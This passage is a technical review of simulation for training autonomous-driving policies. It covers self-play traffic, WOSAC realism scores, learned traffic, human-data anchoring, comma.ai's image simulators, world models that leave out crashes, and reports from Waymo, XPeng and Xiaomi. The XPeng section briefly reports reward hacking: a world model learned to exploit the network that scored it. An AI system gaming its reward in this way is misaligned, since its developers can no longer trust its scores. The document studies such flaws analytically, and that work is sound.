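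Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison, in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained policies by self-play in PufferDrive for 100 billion steps, then tested several planners (programs that choose the ego vehicle's path) on 1,000 recorded scenarios selected for dense traffic and crossing paths. In each test, one of eight kinds of traffic surrounded the ego vehicle. A planner scored zero for a scenario if it caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. Otherwise, the score depended on comfort and lane-keeping.

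The self-play policy caused almost no collisions at any stage of training when it drove among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars and did not steadily fall with more training. Adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping increased the difference. The table gives overall scores out of 100 for four of the planners.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic |
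|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |

SMART is a model trained to predict how recorded traffic continues. It did best among replayed cars, where the self-play policy did worst.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their partners, which is probably right, but the table suggests a further cause. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that never trained with self-play cars, also scored 17% lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic, compared with 22% lower for the self-play policy. Self-play cars seem to be good at keeping out of the way, which makes the scenarios easier for any planner. The near-zero collision rate among copies of the self-play policy is therefore partly due to how readily the cars accommodate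 others, as well as to their shared habits.

Every planner scored lower among cars set to drive cautiously than among cars set to drive aggressively, apparently because hesitant cars block the way. None of these tests included traffic lights or stop signs, so they do not cover the yellow-light case.

Partners that learn alongside the policy can still be better than the alternatives. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares training methods for policies that plan directly from sensor data. On HUGSIM, a simulator benchmark, self-play scored 33.2, 3.1 points more than training a single car and 14.6 more than imitation. In one example, the car ahead slowed to a stop. The imitation policy ran into it, while the self-play policy slowed down and then steered around it. Recordings contain few of the moments just before such a stop, so the imitation policy had few examples to learn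 from.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Simulated drivers that learn from recordings might avoid the faults of both replayed and IDM cars. The usual measure of their quality is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark calculates how likely the real continuation was, judging by those 32 versions, on nine measures:

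- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions
- distance to the road edge, and departures from the road

The realism score is a weighted average over N scenarios,

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\, m_{ij}$$

where m_ij is the likelihood score for measure j in scenario i and w_j is the weight of that measure. On the interactive scenarios that Distelzweig and colleagues selected, the recordings themselves scored 0.80, IDM cars 0.67 and random driving 0.41. Most competing models therefore fall within a narrow range.

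The score measures resemblance to recordings, not driving quality. *SPACeR* describes a simulated driver that got a low map score for continuing along the road, without touching the kerb, when the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Where sensor noise makes recorded cars appear to collide, a model scores higher if it reproduces the collision.

Realistic traffic may also be unsuitable for training. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Simulation* that the world model drives every car in the challenge, including the ego vehicle, whereas in training a separate policy drives the ego vehicle. They ran each scenario with the model controlling every car, and again with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded path.

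In one scenario, the recorded driver stopped at a junction when the light turned yellow, but the model TrafficBots V1.5 drove the ego vehicle through without slowing. When the ego vehicle instead repeated the recorded stop, the car behind, which the model still controlled, did not react and hit it. Training in this simulator would penalise a policy for stopping at a yellow light, as in the log-replay example, even though the car behind was able to react.

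To find such cases, the team added two metrics:

$$\Delta\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_i - \hat{\mathcal{M}}_i \qquad\qquad \Delta\mathcal{M}_i^{sim} = \mathcal{M}_i^{sim} - \hat{\mathcal{M}}_i^{sim}$$

The hat marks the run in which the ego vehicle repeats its recorded path, and "sim" means that the score leaves the ego vehicle out. A positive value means that the traffic became less realistic when the model no longer controlled the ego vehicle. Each metric compensates for a weakness in the other. A replayed ego vehicle matches the recording perfectly, which raises the overall score and can hide less realistic behaviour by other road users. Leaving the ego vehicle out avoids this, but can miss a car that drives into it. The team counted a model as confused in a scenario if either metric exceeded 0.05, the difference in realism at the time between TrafficBots and the leading model in the challenge.

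| Model | Realism score | Scenarios in which the model was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often, while SMART was the most realistic and was hardly ever confused. Schofield and colleagues attribute these differences to how the models were trained. TrafficBots and GUMP are trained by generating the movements of all cars together, so their training rarely includes a car whose movements they did not generate. SMART is trained to predict the next movement from recorded movements, which it did not generate.

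Control dropout gives the other models similar experience. During training, each car has a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's prediction. The method more than halved TrafficBots' confusion rate and reduced its realism score by only 0.007.

The challenge also scores only some of the cars in each scene, sometimes leaving out ones that affect the ego vehicle. When the team added those cars, the confusion rate of the original TrafficBots rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

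Schofield and colleagues did not train a driving policy in any of these models, so the harm to a policy is a reasonable inference, not a measured result. Their test may understate the problem because the replayed ego vehicle drives like a person. A policy early in training swerves and stops for no reason, which is less like the driving in the recordings.

### Learned traffic in nuPlan

*nuPlan-R* replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. Only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle react to it, and the rest replay their recordings. The team tested eight planners and the recorded human driver's path in both the IDM traffic and the new traffic. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

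| Planner | Hard scenarios, IDM | Hard scenarios, learned | Random scenarios, IDM | Random scenarios, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 | 75.9 | 94.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion-Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 |

Traffic that reacts more like people changed the ranking only on the hard scenarios, where interaction was difficult. PDM-Closed fell from second to fourth on these, behind both imitation planners, but stayed first on the random scenarios.

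The scores for the recorded human path are the best evidence here against IDM traffic. The real driver's path scored only 68.8 on the hard scenarios, less than a rule-based planner, because the IDM cars did not behave like the cars the driver had dealt with. But the human path also has an advantage in the new traffic, because the reacting cars learned from recordings and the other cars replay them. Planners that imitate nuPlan drivers may benefit in the same way. Their higher scores could mean that they interact better with people, or that the test had become more like their training data.

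Testing the planners in traffic from a different model would be a partial check. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes one candidate, a version of SMART retrained on nuPlan recordings, although its training data come from the same source. The planners in the comparison either follow rules or learned from recordings, so the results concern how traffic affects testing, not what a policy would learn by training among the new cars.

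### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Another approach keeps self-play but discourages the policy from drifting too far from human habits. Cornelisse and colleagues first train an anchor, a policy that imitates a small amount of recorded driving. They then train a new policy by self-play, with PufferDrive's basic rewards for goals, collisions and leaving the road, and add a penalty for differing from the anchor:

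$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{PPO}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

L_PPO is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, τ is the anchor and π_θ is the policy in training. D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ after an observation o, and λ, set to 0.075, controls the penalty's strength. The average covers situations that the new policy gets into, so the anchor also influences training in situations missing from the recordings.

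In 10,000 test scenarios with replayed cars, the policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1%, compared with 0.7% when 30 minutes of human driving was used and 0.8% with 30 hours. Collisions were also milder with human data, as the share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy anchored to human driving took 6.4 s on average to finish a scenario, compared with 3.8 s without human data. Discounting rewards a self-play policy for finishing sooner, and the anchor partly corrects this.

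With 30 minutes of human data, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6% without it, while collisions of any kind, including those that were not the policy's fault, fell from 2.7% to 2.0%. The combined rate of the two failures therefore stayed about the same, and it fell only with 3 hours of data or more.

The team also varied the number of maps used in self-play and tested the policies on 200 especially interactive scenarios. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the policy caused a collision.

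| Training maps | Human data | Among IDM cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| 10,000 | None | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 30 minutes | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 3 hours | 3.6% | 2.8% |

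With 100 maps, 30 minutes of human data cut collisions among IDM cars by more than 40%. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 10,000, without human data, cut them by almost 90%. With 10,000 maps, the human data no longer helped among IDM cars but still helped among replayed cars. A plausible reason is that IDM cars do not follow human conventions, while replayed cars at least follow human paths.

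It is unclear why 3 hours of data did worse than 30 minutes with 100 maps. The 3-hour anchor drove better by itself, completing 54% of scenarios among replayed cars without a failure, compared with 37% for the 30-minute anchor. The difference may be partly chance. The reported margins of about one percentage point are what one would get by treating all 2,000 runs as independent, but these were ten runs of each of 200 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario probably often end the same way. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not yet understand how the anchor's properties affect the result.

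*SPACeR* uses a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART trained on a large set of Waymo recordings. It rewards actions that the anchor considers likely and penalises differences from the anchor's action probabilities. The resulting policy had a realism score of 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Most of the gain came from the penalty. An anchor with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded movements in the main experiments, so some human behaviour also entered the training that way.

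SPACeR also used its policies as traffic for testing 38 planners. The planners' scores in this traffic correlated less with their log-replay scores than did their scores in traffic from the best imitation model. SPACeR interprets this as a sign that its cars react more. That may be so, but unrealistic reactions would also lower the correlation.

### Whether self-play needs human data

Wu and colleagues and the *SHRED* team, both at Applied Intuition, argue that large and varied self-play makes human demonstrations unnecessary. Recordings are mostly routine driving, they say, and a policy that imitates them will have the same gaps. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that there are too many ways to reach a destination safely, and that nothing in self-play favours the way people drive. Designers can narrow the options with extra rewards, but this takes a lot of work and can easily go wrong.

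Systems trained without demonstrations still contain human conventions, so the two sides are closer than this suggests. Gigaflow's designers tuned nine reward terms. SHRED's rewards encourage pedestrians to use pavements and crosswalks. Wu and colleagues report that their policy learned to drive on the left without explicit instruction, but their maps store the direction of each lane and their simulator penalises driving against it. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether rewards and maps can also convey conventions that are hard to write down, such as who goes first when two drivers arrive at almost the same time.

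Benchmark scores partly support the Applied Intuition side. Distelzweig and colleagues' plain self-play policy scored 67.2 in nuPlan, while the policies from Gigaflow and Wu and colleagues scored about 94. None of the three used human demonstrations. Richer rewards and more variety can evidently make up much of the difference, and Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied reward weights with narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. But the nuPlan test uses IDM cars, which Wu and colleagues also used in training. Gigaflow did not train with them, so its score is better evidence of transfer. The benchmark is also fairly easy, since PDM-Closed scores 92.1 by following lanes and checking for collisions.

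*SHRED* reports a realism score of 0.631 on the 2023 WOSAC, against 0.619 for Gigaflow. The score fell to 0.604 when cars, cyclists and pedestrians shared the same rewards and motion model, which supports the case for variety. It also reports higher realism than earlier self-play methods with human-trained anchors. The challenge has changed its scoring since 2023, so these figures are not comparable with SPACeR's 0.741. A realism score also averages over many ordinary moments, so it may be barely affected by who gave way to whom.

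The experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues isolate the effect of human data better, because the amount of data changed while the reward and the maps stayed the same. However, they deliberately kept the reward minimal. Their results show that human data helps a policy that has few other reasons to follow driving conventions, but not whether it would improve a system like Gigaflow. Adding a 30-minute anchor of human data to such a system and changing nothing else would test this.

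The research groups overlap, so the results are not fully independent. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote the Gigaflow paper, the human-data paper and the study by Distelzweig and colleagues, and three people who co-wrote SPACeR later worked on both demonstration-free systems at Applied Intuition.

None of these studies tested a policy among people who could respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues call the transfer from their simulated tests to real roads an open question. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes a commercial system that combines self-play traffic with human driving data. The system makes the traffic harder to handle by, for example, telling 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once. The company gives no road results for the self-play part. A separate safety layer checks each planned path before the truck follows it, so even a good road record would not show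 how well the policy itself had learned to deal with human drivers.

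## Experiments on simulated sensors and learned world models

The policies in the previous experiments mostly received the positions of other road users as numbers. A policy that drives from camera images can also learn from flaws that exist only in simulated images. Comma.ai encountered this problem when it trained policies in two kinds of image simulator, tested them in a third and released them to its users.

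### A shortcut in warped images

The simpler of comma.ai's simulators uses image reprojection, and Goff and colleagues found that the policy used its flaws as a shortcut.

Suppose the policy has drifted half a metre to the right of the recorded path. The new viewpoint uncovers strips of background, along the right-hand edges of nearby objects, that the real camera did not record. The simulator fills these strips with estimated content, which looks smeared. The correct action is to steer left, so the rule "smears on the right, steer left" works every time in the simulator, and the policy can follow it without using the lane lines. Real images contain no such smears, so a policy that relied only on this rule would react to every real image as if the car were on its path, and would not correct a drift.

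### A limit of about 700 bits

Comma.ai's policy consists of two networks. The first is a feature extractor trained to predict lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the ego vehicle's future path. It turns each image into a list of numbers. A second, smaller network takes the last two seconds of these numbers and outputs the action. The extractor stays fixed while the smaller network trains in the simulator.

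To keep the flaws from reaching the smaller network, the team limited how much information the extractor can pass on. During training, it added Gaussian noise to the extractor's output. A number with such noise added can carry at most

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

bits, where SNR is the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance. If the two are equal, each number carries at most half a bit. If the signal's variance is 15 times the noise's, each carries at most two bits. The total limit is about 700 bits, which 1,400 numbers would reach at the lower ratio and 350 at the higher one. By comparison, an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels, the size that comma.ai's world model works with, takes up about 786,000 bits. The extractor therefore has to discard almost everything, and its training favours keeping whatever helps to predict lanes, roads and cars.

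The bottleneck's limit on information would not exclude the shortcut by itself, because the car's displacement takes less than seven bits to encode. Measured to the nearest 10 cm and up to 4 m either side, the displacement has only 81 possible values. The bottleneck probably works because encoding the smears does little to improve the extractor's predictions, at least if the extractor was trained on ordinary recordings. Goff and colleagues report no results for a policy without the bottleneck, so the size of its effect is unknown.

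### Errors in comma.ai's world model

The company's world model generates each image instead of warping a recorded one, which avoids the smears but introduces other errors. To measure one of them, the team gave the model a smooth sideways movement of half a metre over 25 frames (five seconds) as input. A separate network then estimated the car's displacement from the generated images. On average over 1,500 runs, the estimated displacement was in the right direction but less than half a metre.

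The model's use of later frames may be part of the cause, because those frames pull each simulated drive back towards the human driver's path. If the target actions are based on the commanded position, a policy trained on these images would learn to steer back slightly too hard for the displacement they show.

The world model also works on compressed images, and the compression removes some information about speed. When a network estimated the car's forward speed from compressed images, its average error was 0.59 m/s, compared with 0.46 m/s with the original images. Its error in locating lane lines stayed at 16 cm. Losing speed information would therefore matter more to a policy that controls braking than to one that only steers.

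### Tests in simulation, on recordings and with users

The table compares a policy trained only on recordings with policies trained in each of the two simulators. Comma.ai released only the simulator-trained policies to users.

| | Recordings only | Image reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
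| Average path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Users' trips | – | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of driving time engaged | – | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance engaged | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The lane-centring and lane-change tests ran in MetaDrive, whose images come from a graphics engine and have no warping flaws. A policy that relied on those flaws to steer should have failed there, so these results are good evidence that the reprojection policy had learned to steer by the road itself.

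On 1,500 recorded drives, the three policies ranked in the reverse order, and the one that failed most of the closed-loop tests had the lowest error. In a recording, the human driver keeps the car on course whatever the policy predicts, so the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes.

The field data come from about two months of driving by 500 users of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. They show that people were willing to use both policies, but engagement is a weak measure of safety. Drivers can leave the system on where it drives badly and needs close watching, or switch it off in town because they don't expect it to work well there. The system was on for under a third of the time but about half the distance, so cars averaged about two and a half times the speed with it on as with it off. Most of the use was presumably on fast roads, where keeping to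 a lane is easier.

Goff and colleagues do not report the number of crashes or interventions. They also do not explain how they divided the trips between the two policies, so the small difference in engagement could come from the drivers or the roads. They give no field data for the policy trained only on recordings, so the evidence that simulator training helps comes from the MetaDrive tests.

The released policies controlled only the steering. A conventional adaptive cruise control set the speed, using radar and a detector for the car ahead, so the policies did not control whether the car stopped at a traffic light. The world model tended to turn lights green to fit later frames. This was harmless for these policies, but a policy that also controlled the brakes could learn from it that a red light changes by the time the car arrives.

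### Rendered images and cleaned recordings

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated images change a planner's output. They rebuilt scenes from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, using 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. They then gave three published planners both the real and the rebuilt images. As long as the car stayed on its recorded path, the planners' errors were almost the same with both. When one planner, UniAD, controlled the car, its errors grew much larger, which suggests that the main problem was the planner's own drift.

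This result covers only a narrow kind of sensor error. A rebuilt scene copies the exposure, noise and blur of the camera that made the recording, so close agreement does not show how a planner would perform with a different camera or a dirty lens.

The rendering also gets worse away from the recorded path. Lin and colleagues therefore discard any simulated drive that strays beyond a set distance, much as comma.ai usually keeps the car within 4 m. This exposes the policy to fewer artefacts during training, but it also means the policy isn't trained to recover from large errors.

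The team used the remaining drives to train one network to correct a planner's path and another to choose among the corrected paths. In 70 test scenes on HUGSIM, UniAD's score rose from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100, and its route completion rose from 39% to 94%. The planner LTF gained the least, rising from 46.7 to 60.0, and its score for avoiding collisions fell slightly. The same simulator supplied the training and test images, so a planner that had learned to use rendering flaws would have kept that advantage in the test.

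World models can also generate cleaner images than real cameras produce when faulty recordings are removed from their training data. *X-World 1.6* (XPeng's GWM Team, 2026) describes removing recordings with sudden flicker, coloured stripes, dirty or blocked lenses, strong colour casts or overexposure. The team compares the views from each car's cameras so that it can remove a faulty view but keep fog, rain and darkness, which affect several cameras at once. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (Xiaomi's Auto World Model Team, 2026) similarly describes removing clips that are badly blurred or far too dark or bright.

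This filtering makes sense for a model that has to generate clear video, but it may introduce simulator bias into a driving policy, because the policy will get little practice driving with one bad camera or telling a camera fault from a real change in the scene. Flickering signal lamps raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer could measure the effect by adding the removed defects back to the generated images, training one policy with them and one without, and testing both on recordings from faulty cameras. For lidar, the developer could run a similar comparison by removing some of the returns from rain-soaked or dark surfaces.

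### World models that leave out crashes

A world model trained on ordinary driving has hardly any examples of what happens when a car drives into something. In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that existing models tend to predict a safe outcome in such cases, and called this optimistic bias. A model given a path that leads into a pedestrian may generate a future in which the pedestrian has vanished, and it may turn grass into asphalt when the path crosses a lawn.

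A world model that leaves out crashes can mislead a policy. Suppose that each attempt to squeeze through a gap earns 1 point for progress, waiting earns nothing, and one attempt in ten ends in a crash that loses 20 points. Squeezing through then earns −1 point on average, so the policy should wait. If the world model leaves out 80% of the crashes, the average becomes +0.6, and the policy learns to take the gap. This happens whenever the model leaves out more than half of the crashes. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy attempt such manoeuvres more often, because it favours actions whose rewards the simulator overestimates.

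#### Measuring the bias

Yan and colleagues built a test of 450 clips, each with an unsafe path lasting three seconds. The model receives the path and predicts which cells of a three-dimensional grid will be occupied, each cell being a 40 cm cube. The main score looks only at the region V around the car's future path:

$$f\text{-IoU} = \frac{|\hat{O} \cap O \cap V|}{|(\hat{O} \cup O) \cap V|}$$

Here Ô is the set of cells the model predicts are occupied and O is the correct set. If a wall fills 100 cells in this region and the model predicts 20 of them and no others, the score is 20%. A second score makes a similar comparison for each vehicle and pedestrian, to detect road users that vanish.

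Two existing world models, DOME and I²-World, scored 14.2 and 21.4 on the main measure, while the team's corrected model scored 45.9. On the measure for individual road users, the three scored 8.8, 14.2 and 25.1, so even the corrected model often misplaces the objects the car is about to hit.

#### Adding synthetic failures

The correction is mainly new training data. The team generated 1,800 failures from nuScenes recordings. In 40% of them the car collides with another road user, in 30% it collides with a fixed object, and in 30% it leaves the road. A program picks a target, such as a wall or another car's predicted position, and gradually bends the car's path towards it. At step k of K, the target has weight (k/K)², so the car drifts slowly at first and then more sharply. The program then shifts the recorded scene to match the car's new position. During training, one sample in five comes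 from these failures.

The team also changed the model itself, adding a penalty for when the predicted car leaves the path it was given. Without this penalty, a model could show the car swerving instead of crashing.

To see how this affects a policy, they used reinforcement learning inside different world models to further train DiffusionDrive, a planner first trained by imitation. They scored the resulting planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks short planned paths against replayed traffic.

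| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.1 |
| Further training in an ordinary world model | 85.3 |
| With synthetic failures added | 89.1 |
| With changes to the model as well | 89.3 |
| With a more detailed reward as well | 89.8 |

The fall from 88.1 to 85.3 is direct evidence that an over-optimistic world model can make a policy worse. It is unclear which ordinary world model caused the fall. *AD-R1* (2026) names I²-World, but its supplement lists the same 85.3 beside the accuracy scores that the paper gives for DOME.

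According to the supplement, the score rose from 88.2 when failures made up 10% of the samples to 89.8 at 20%, but fell to 87.4 at 50%. At 50%, the model predicted danger about as well as at 20%, but predicted the rest of the scene less accurately. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the simplified physics of the synthetic failures. The program moves only the ego vehicle, so other drivers in these clips do not brake or swerve to avoid it.

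Safety improved less than one would infer from the scores. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.6%, while its score for staying on the drivable area rose more, from 96.2 to 97.5, as did its score for progress, from 82.2 to 84.8. When the team removed the safety penalties from the reward, the policy still scored 88.5, slightly above the original. The risk test also has a weakness. Its unsafe clips are synthetic, like the training failures, so the corrected model may partly have learned what a synthetic crash looks like.

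### Crashes and near misses as training data

Real crashes are too rare to fill a training set, so other teams have looked for substitutes. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) combined about four million clips of real driving from online videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM with 88,000 simulated clips from CARLA. In some of the CARLA clips, the car's steering and speed changed at random. The model learns what roads look like from the real clips and what happens when a car drives badly from the CARLA clips.

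The team trained the same model with and without the CARLA clips, which isolates their effect. On Waymo recordings that neither version had seen, the generated video followed a commanded path with an average error of 0.86 with the CARLA clips and 1.18 without them. Vista, an earlier model trained only on real driving, had an error of 1.89. Human drivers had taken all of these paths. No recording shows the right outcome for dangerous paths, so the team asked people to compare videos of them, and they most often preferred ReSim's.

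ReSim can also help to choose between planners. A second network, trained on CARLA's scores for violations, rates the generated video. In 300 NAVSIM scenes where one of two planners failed and the other succeeded, the planners scored 47.7 and 47.2 on their own. Choosing between them by ReSim's rating scored 74.1, or 69.7 if ReSim had trained without CARLA data. Averaging the two planned paths scored 66.8, and always choosing the better one would have scored 94.2. Choosing by ReSim's rating therefore helps but still often picks the wrong path. Yang and colleagues leave training a policy inside ReSim to future work, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning would exploit the remaining errors.

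*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one network as both policy and world model. The network learns from unsafe paths without having to predict how they end. For each recorded scene, a program searches a library of 16,000 paths for ones that stay within a metre of the human driver's path on average but receive a NAVSIM score of zero. The search found usable examples for 86% of the training scenes. The policy could not easily have supplied these examples itself, because eight paths it generated for the same scene differed by only 2 cm on average.

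Training then adds a penalty for planning too close to an unsafe path:

$$\ell = \max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

Here, a is the average distance between the human path and the unsafe path, and d is the distance between the policy's path and the unsafe path. If a is 0.8 m and the policy plans a path 0.5 m from the unsafe one, the penalty is 0.22. On the human path itself, d equals a and the penalty is zero, so the two parts of the training do not conflict.

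The method scored 40.4 on NAVSIM's hard scenarios, 4.1% more than the best comparable system, and 93.3 on its ordinary ones, compared with 92.9. On HUGSIM, where it had not trained, it scored 30.6, compared with 27.2 for a similar policy. The gains are modest, but the method avoids the problem of an optimistic world model because a scoring program decides what is unsafe. However, the policy learns any mistakes in that program, which tests each path among replayed cars that do not react.

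Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, accept that predicted outcomes will be wrong and try to correct for it. They split the value of choosing a path τ in situation s into two parts:

$$A(s,\tau) = \Phi(s,\tau) + \Delta(s,\tau)$$

A is how much better the path actually turns out than the policy's usual choice, Φ is the estimate of A from predicted futures, and Δ is the error in that estimate. Predictions take little compute, so the policy can compare many paths in every situation. The team then approximates Δ from what happens when the policy actually drives, using events such as collisions and traffic violations. Even if Φ is biased, it reduces the variance of what remains to be learned, as long as its covariance with A is more than half its own variance.

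Chen, Ye and colleagues report that their method improves three types of policy more than competing methods do on Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in CARLA. The driving used to correct the predictions also takes place in CARLA, so the method can remove errors relative to CARLA but not any bias in CARLA itself.

### What Waymo, XPeng and Xiaomi report

#### Waymo

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model for simulating driving, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes further training that lets the model generate lidar data for Waymo's own sensors as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the car does in a recorded scene or create situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. According to Bloomberg's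 *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses these simulations to train its driving system on rare events.

These are descriptions of what the model can generate, not measurements of its accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to check for the rarest events. If no Waymo car has encountered an elephant, for example, there is no real lidar recording of one to compare with the simulated data.

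#### XPeng

XPeng uses its world model to test and train driving policies. Most measurements in *X-World 1.6* compare the model with version 1.0. In one test, a policy planned one path from real video and another from generated video of the same case. With the new version, the average distance between the ends of the two paths was 20.9% smaller, and the share of cases in which they ended within 2 m of each other rose by 9.4 percentage points. This measure is useful because it counts only image errors that change the planned path. However, XPeng gives no absolute distances, so the remaining error could be small or large.

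Reviewers also checked whether the simulator could reproduce known failures of XPeng's policies. The new version did this better in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. Again, these figures do not measure how often either version reproduced the failures.

XPeng's model compresses four video frames into one unit, so a traffic light that changes colour within those frames could come out as a mixture of colours. XPeng therefore supplies the light's state for each frame separately and applies it only to the part of the image that contains the light. The developer still chooses when the light changes, so a light that looks real can stay yellow for the wrong length of time. XPeng did not separately measure the benefit of this per-frame control.

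The team also encountered reward hacking when training the world model itself. They rewarded the model for generating video in which the car's motion, as estimated by another network, matched the commanded motion. When this was the only reward, the model learned to exploit it. Adding a reward for visual quality made training more stable. A world model that scores well on following commands may therefore have learned to exploit the network that estimates the motion.

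XPeng has trained policies in the simulator, and its road testers noticed improvements, but the company has published no road-test figures. It acknowledges that the model may not correctly restore parts of a scene that have been hidden for a long time. A policy trained on such errors could learn that a cyclist who disappears behind a lorry might not reappear.

#### Xiaomi

Xiaomi trained its model on crashes and other rare events using 37,000 clips from simulators such as CARLA, 29,000 from video generators and 12,000 from public footage, including real collisions. These clips make up about 0.6% of the 12.7 million training samples. In one published example, the generated car closes in on the vehicle ahead, and the impact occurs only when the two touch.

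That example comes from the middle stage of training. The last stage, which produces the faster version that Xiaomi uses as a simulator, contains no crash clips, so the model may lose some of what it learned about crashes. The published example does not test this. The effect on policy training is limited because Xiaomi's simulator detects collisions by checking whether the outlines of the car and an obstacle overlap. If the obstacle vanished from a generated image, the policy would be misled about what lies ahead but would still be penalized for hitting it.

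Xiaomi also tested six versions of its driving policy in both the simulator and real cars, and ranked them by how often they made dangerous lane changes or braked too late. The rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The negative signs presumably mean that a higher score in the simulator went with fewer problems on the road. With only six versions, the uncertainty is large. The usual 95% interval for the strength of the correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and from about 0.09 to 0.98 for late braking. The company also presents these two behaviours as examples, so others may have matched less well.

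A separate experiment used the world model for training. After reinforcement learning in the simulator, a policy collided in 4 of 1,000 test scenes, compared with 12 for the better of two existing policies, and made almost the same progress. The test scenes were new, but they ran in the same simulator as the training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors could also have achieved this result.

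## Trials and incidents on real roads

A trial on a real road can expose errors that every simulator shares. Few teams have published such trials of simulator-trained policies, and most were short, slow and supervised by a safety driver. Comma.ai's release to its users was much larger, but the company measured use rather than safety.

### Ten policies on nine routes

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained ten kinds of policy in the CARLA simulator and used them to steer a full-size car. The team, from the AI company deepsense.ai, Volkswagen and Polish research institutions, ran more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h on nine routes totalling about 2.5 km. Most of the policies received a small camera image and a copy in which a second network had labelled each pixel as road, road marking or anything else.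 Only the labelling network had learned from real images. A conventional controller held the speed.

The simulated streets had no moving cars or pedestrians, so training did not teach the policies to react to them. On the road, the safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky. The main measure, the share of the distance driven without human control, therefore does not separate takeovers for steering mistakes from takeovers for traffic.

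Among the policies that drove reasonably well, simulated scores were a poor predictor of performance on the road, partly because noise can easily reorder policies with similar scores. The match between a policy's steering and a human's on recorded drives was a better predictor, although Osiński and colleagues call the evidence statistically weak. A similar measure was misleading at comma.ai, probably because one of the policies there had learned only by imitating recordings, whereas all of the Osiński policies had learned in simulation.

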